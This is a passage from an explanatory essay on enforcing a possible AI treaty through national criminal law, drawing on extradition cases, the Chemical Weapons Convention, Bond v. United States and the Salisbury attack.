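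The Volkswagen scandal shows that whether a manager faces a foreign court can depend on where he is. American police arrested Oliver Schmidt at Miami airport in January 2017, as he was about to fly home from a holiday. Prosecutors also charged Martin Winterkorn, but he stayed in Germany and never faced an American court. Even a successful extradition can take years. The British technology executive Mike Lynch was charged in the United States in 2018, extradited in 2023 and acquitted in 2024.

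A treaty can reduce these gaps by obliging its members to create the same crime. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, for example, requires each member to make it a crime for people on its territory to do what the treaty bans its government from doing, such as making or using chemical weapons. Each member must also apply those criminal penalties to its citizens abroad and help other members' investigations. The 1970 treaty on aircraft hijacking goes further in one respect by requiring a country that finds a suspect on its territory either to extradite the person or to send the case to its own prosecutors.

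A similar AI treaty could require every member to punish anyone who trains a model above a set computing threshold without a licence, or who defies an order to shut a model down. It would need to define these offences fairly exactly. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical unless someone has it for a permitted purpose. This definition is so broad that American prosecutors used the law implementing the treaty against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on a romantic rival's door handle and mailbox. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law didn't cover such a local crime.

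The convention also depends on governments being willing to enforce it against their own people. After the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, which Britain blamed on Russia's military intelligence service, British prosecutors charged two Russians with offences that included using a chemical weapon. They didn't ask Russia for extradition, because its constitution forbids handing over its citizens. Trager and colleagues leave military and intelligence AI out of their scheme, since they expect progress on it to be much slower, so neither their trade restrictions nor a duty to prosecute would do much about a government's secret laboratory.
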